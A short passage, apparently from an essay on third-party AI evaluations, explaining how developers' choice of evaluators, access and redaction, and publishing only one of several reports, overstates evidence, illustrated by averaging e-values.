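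The developer also usually decides which evaluators to invite, what access to give them and what to redact, as METR found when Anthropic withheld much of its evidence on research speed. If a developer hires three evaluators and publishes one report, it is again picking the best of several results. Suppose all three tested the same null hypothesis and the published e-value is 60. A reader who knows about the other two evaluators can count their e-values as zero and average the three to get 20. Without that knowledge, the reader would take the evidence to be three times as strong.
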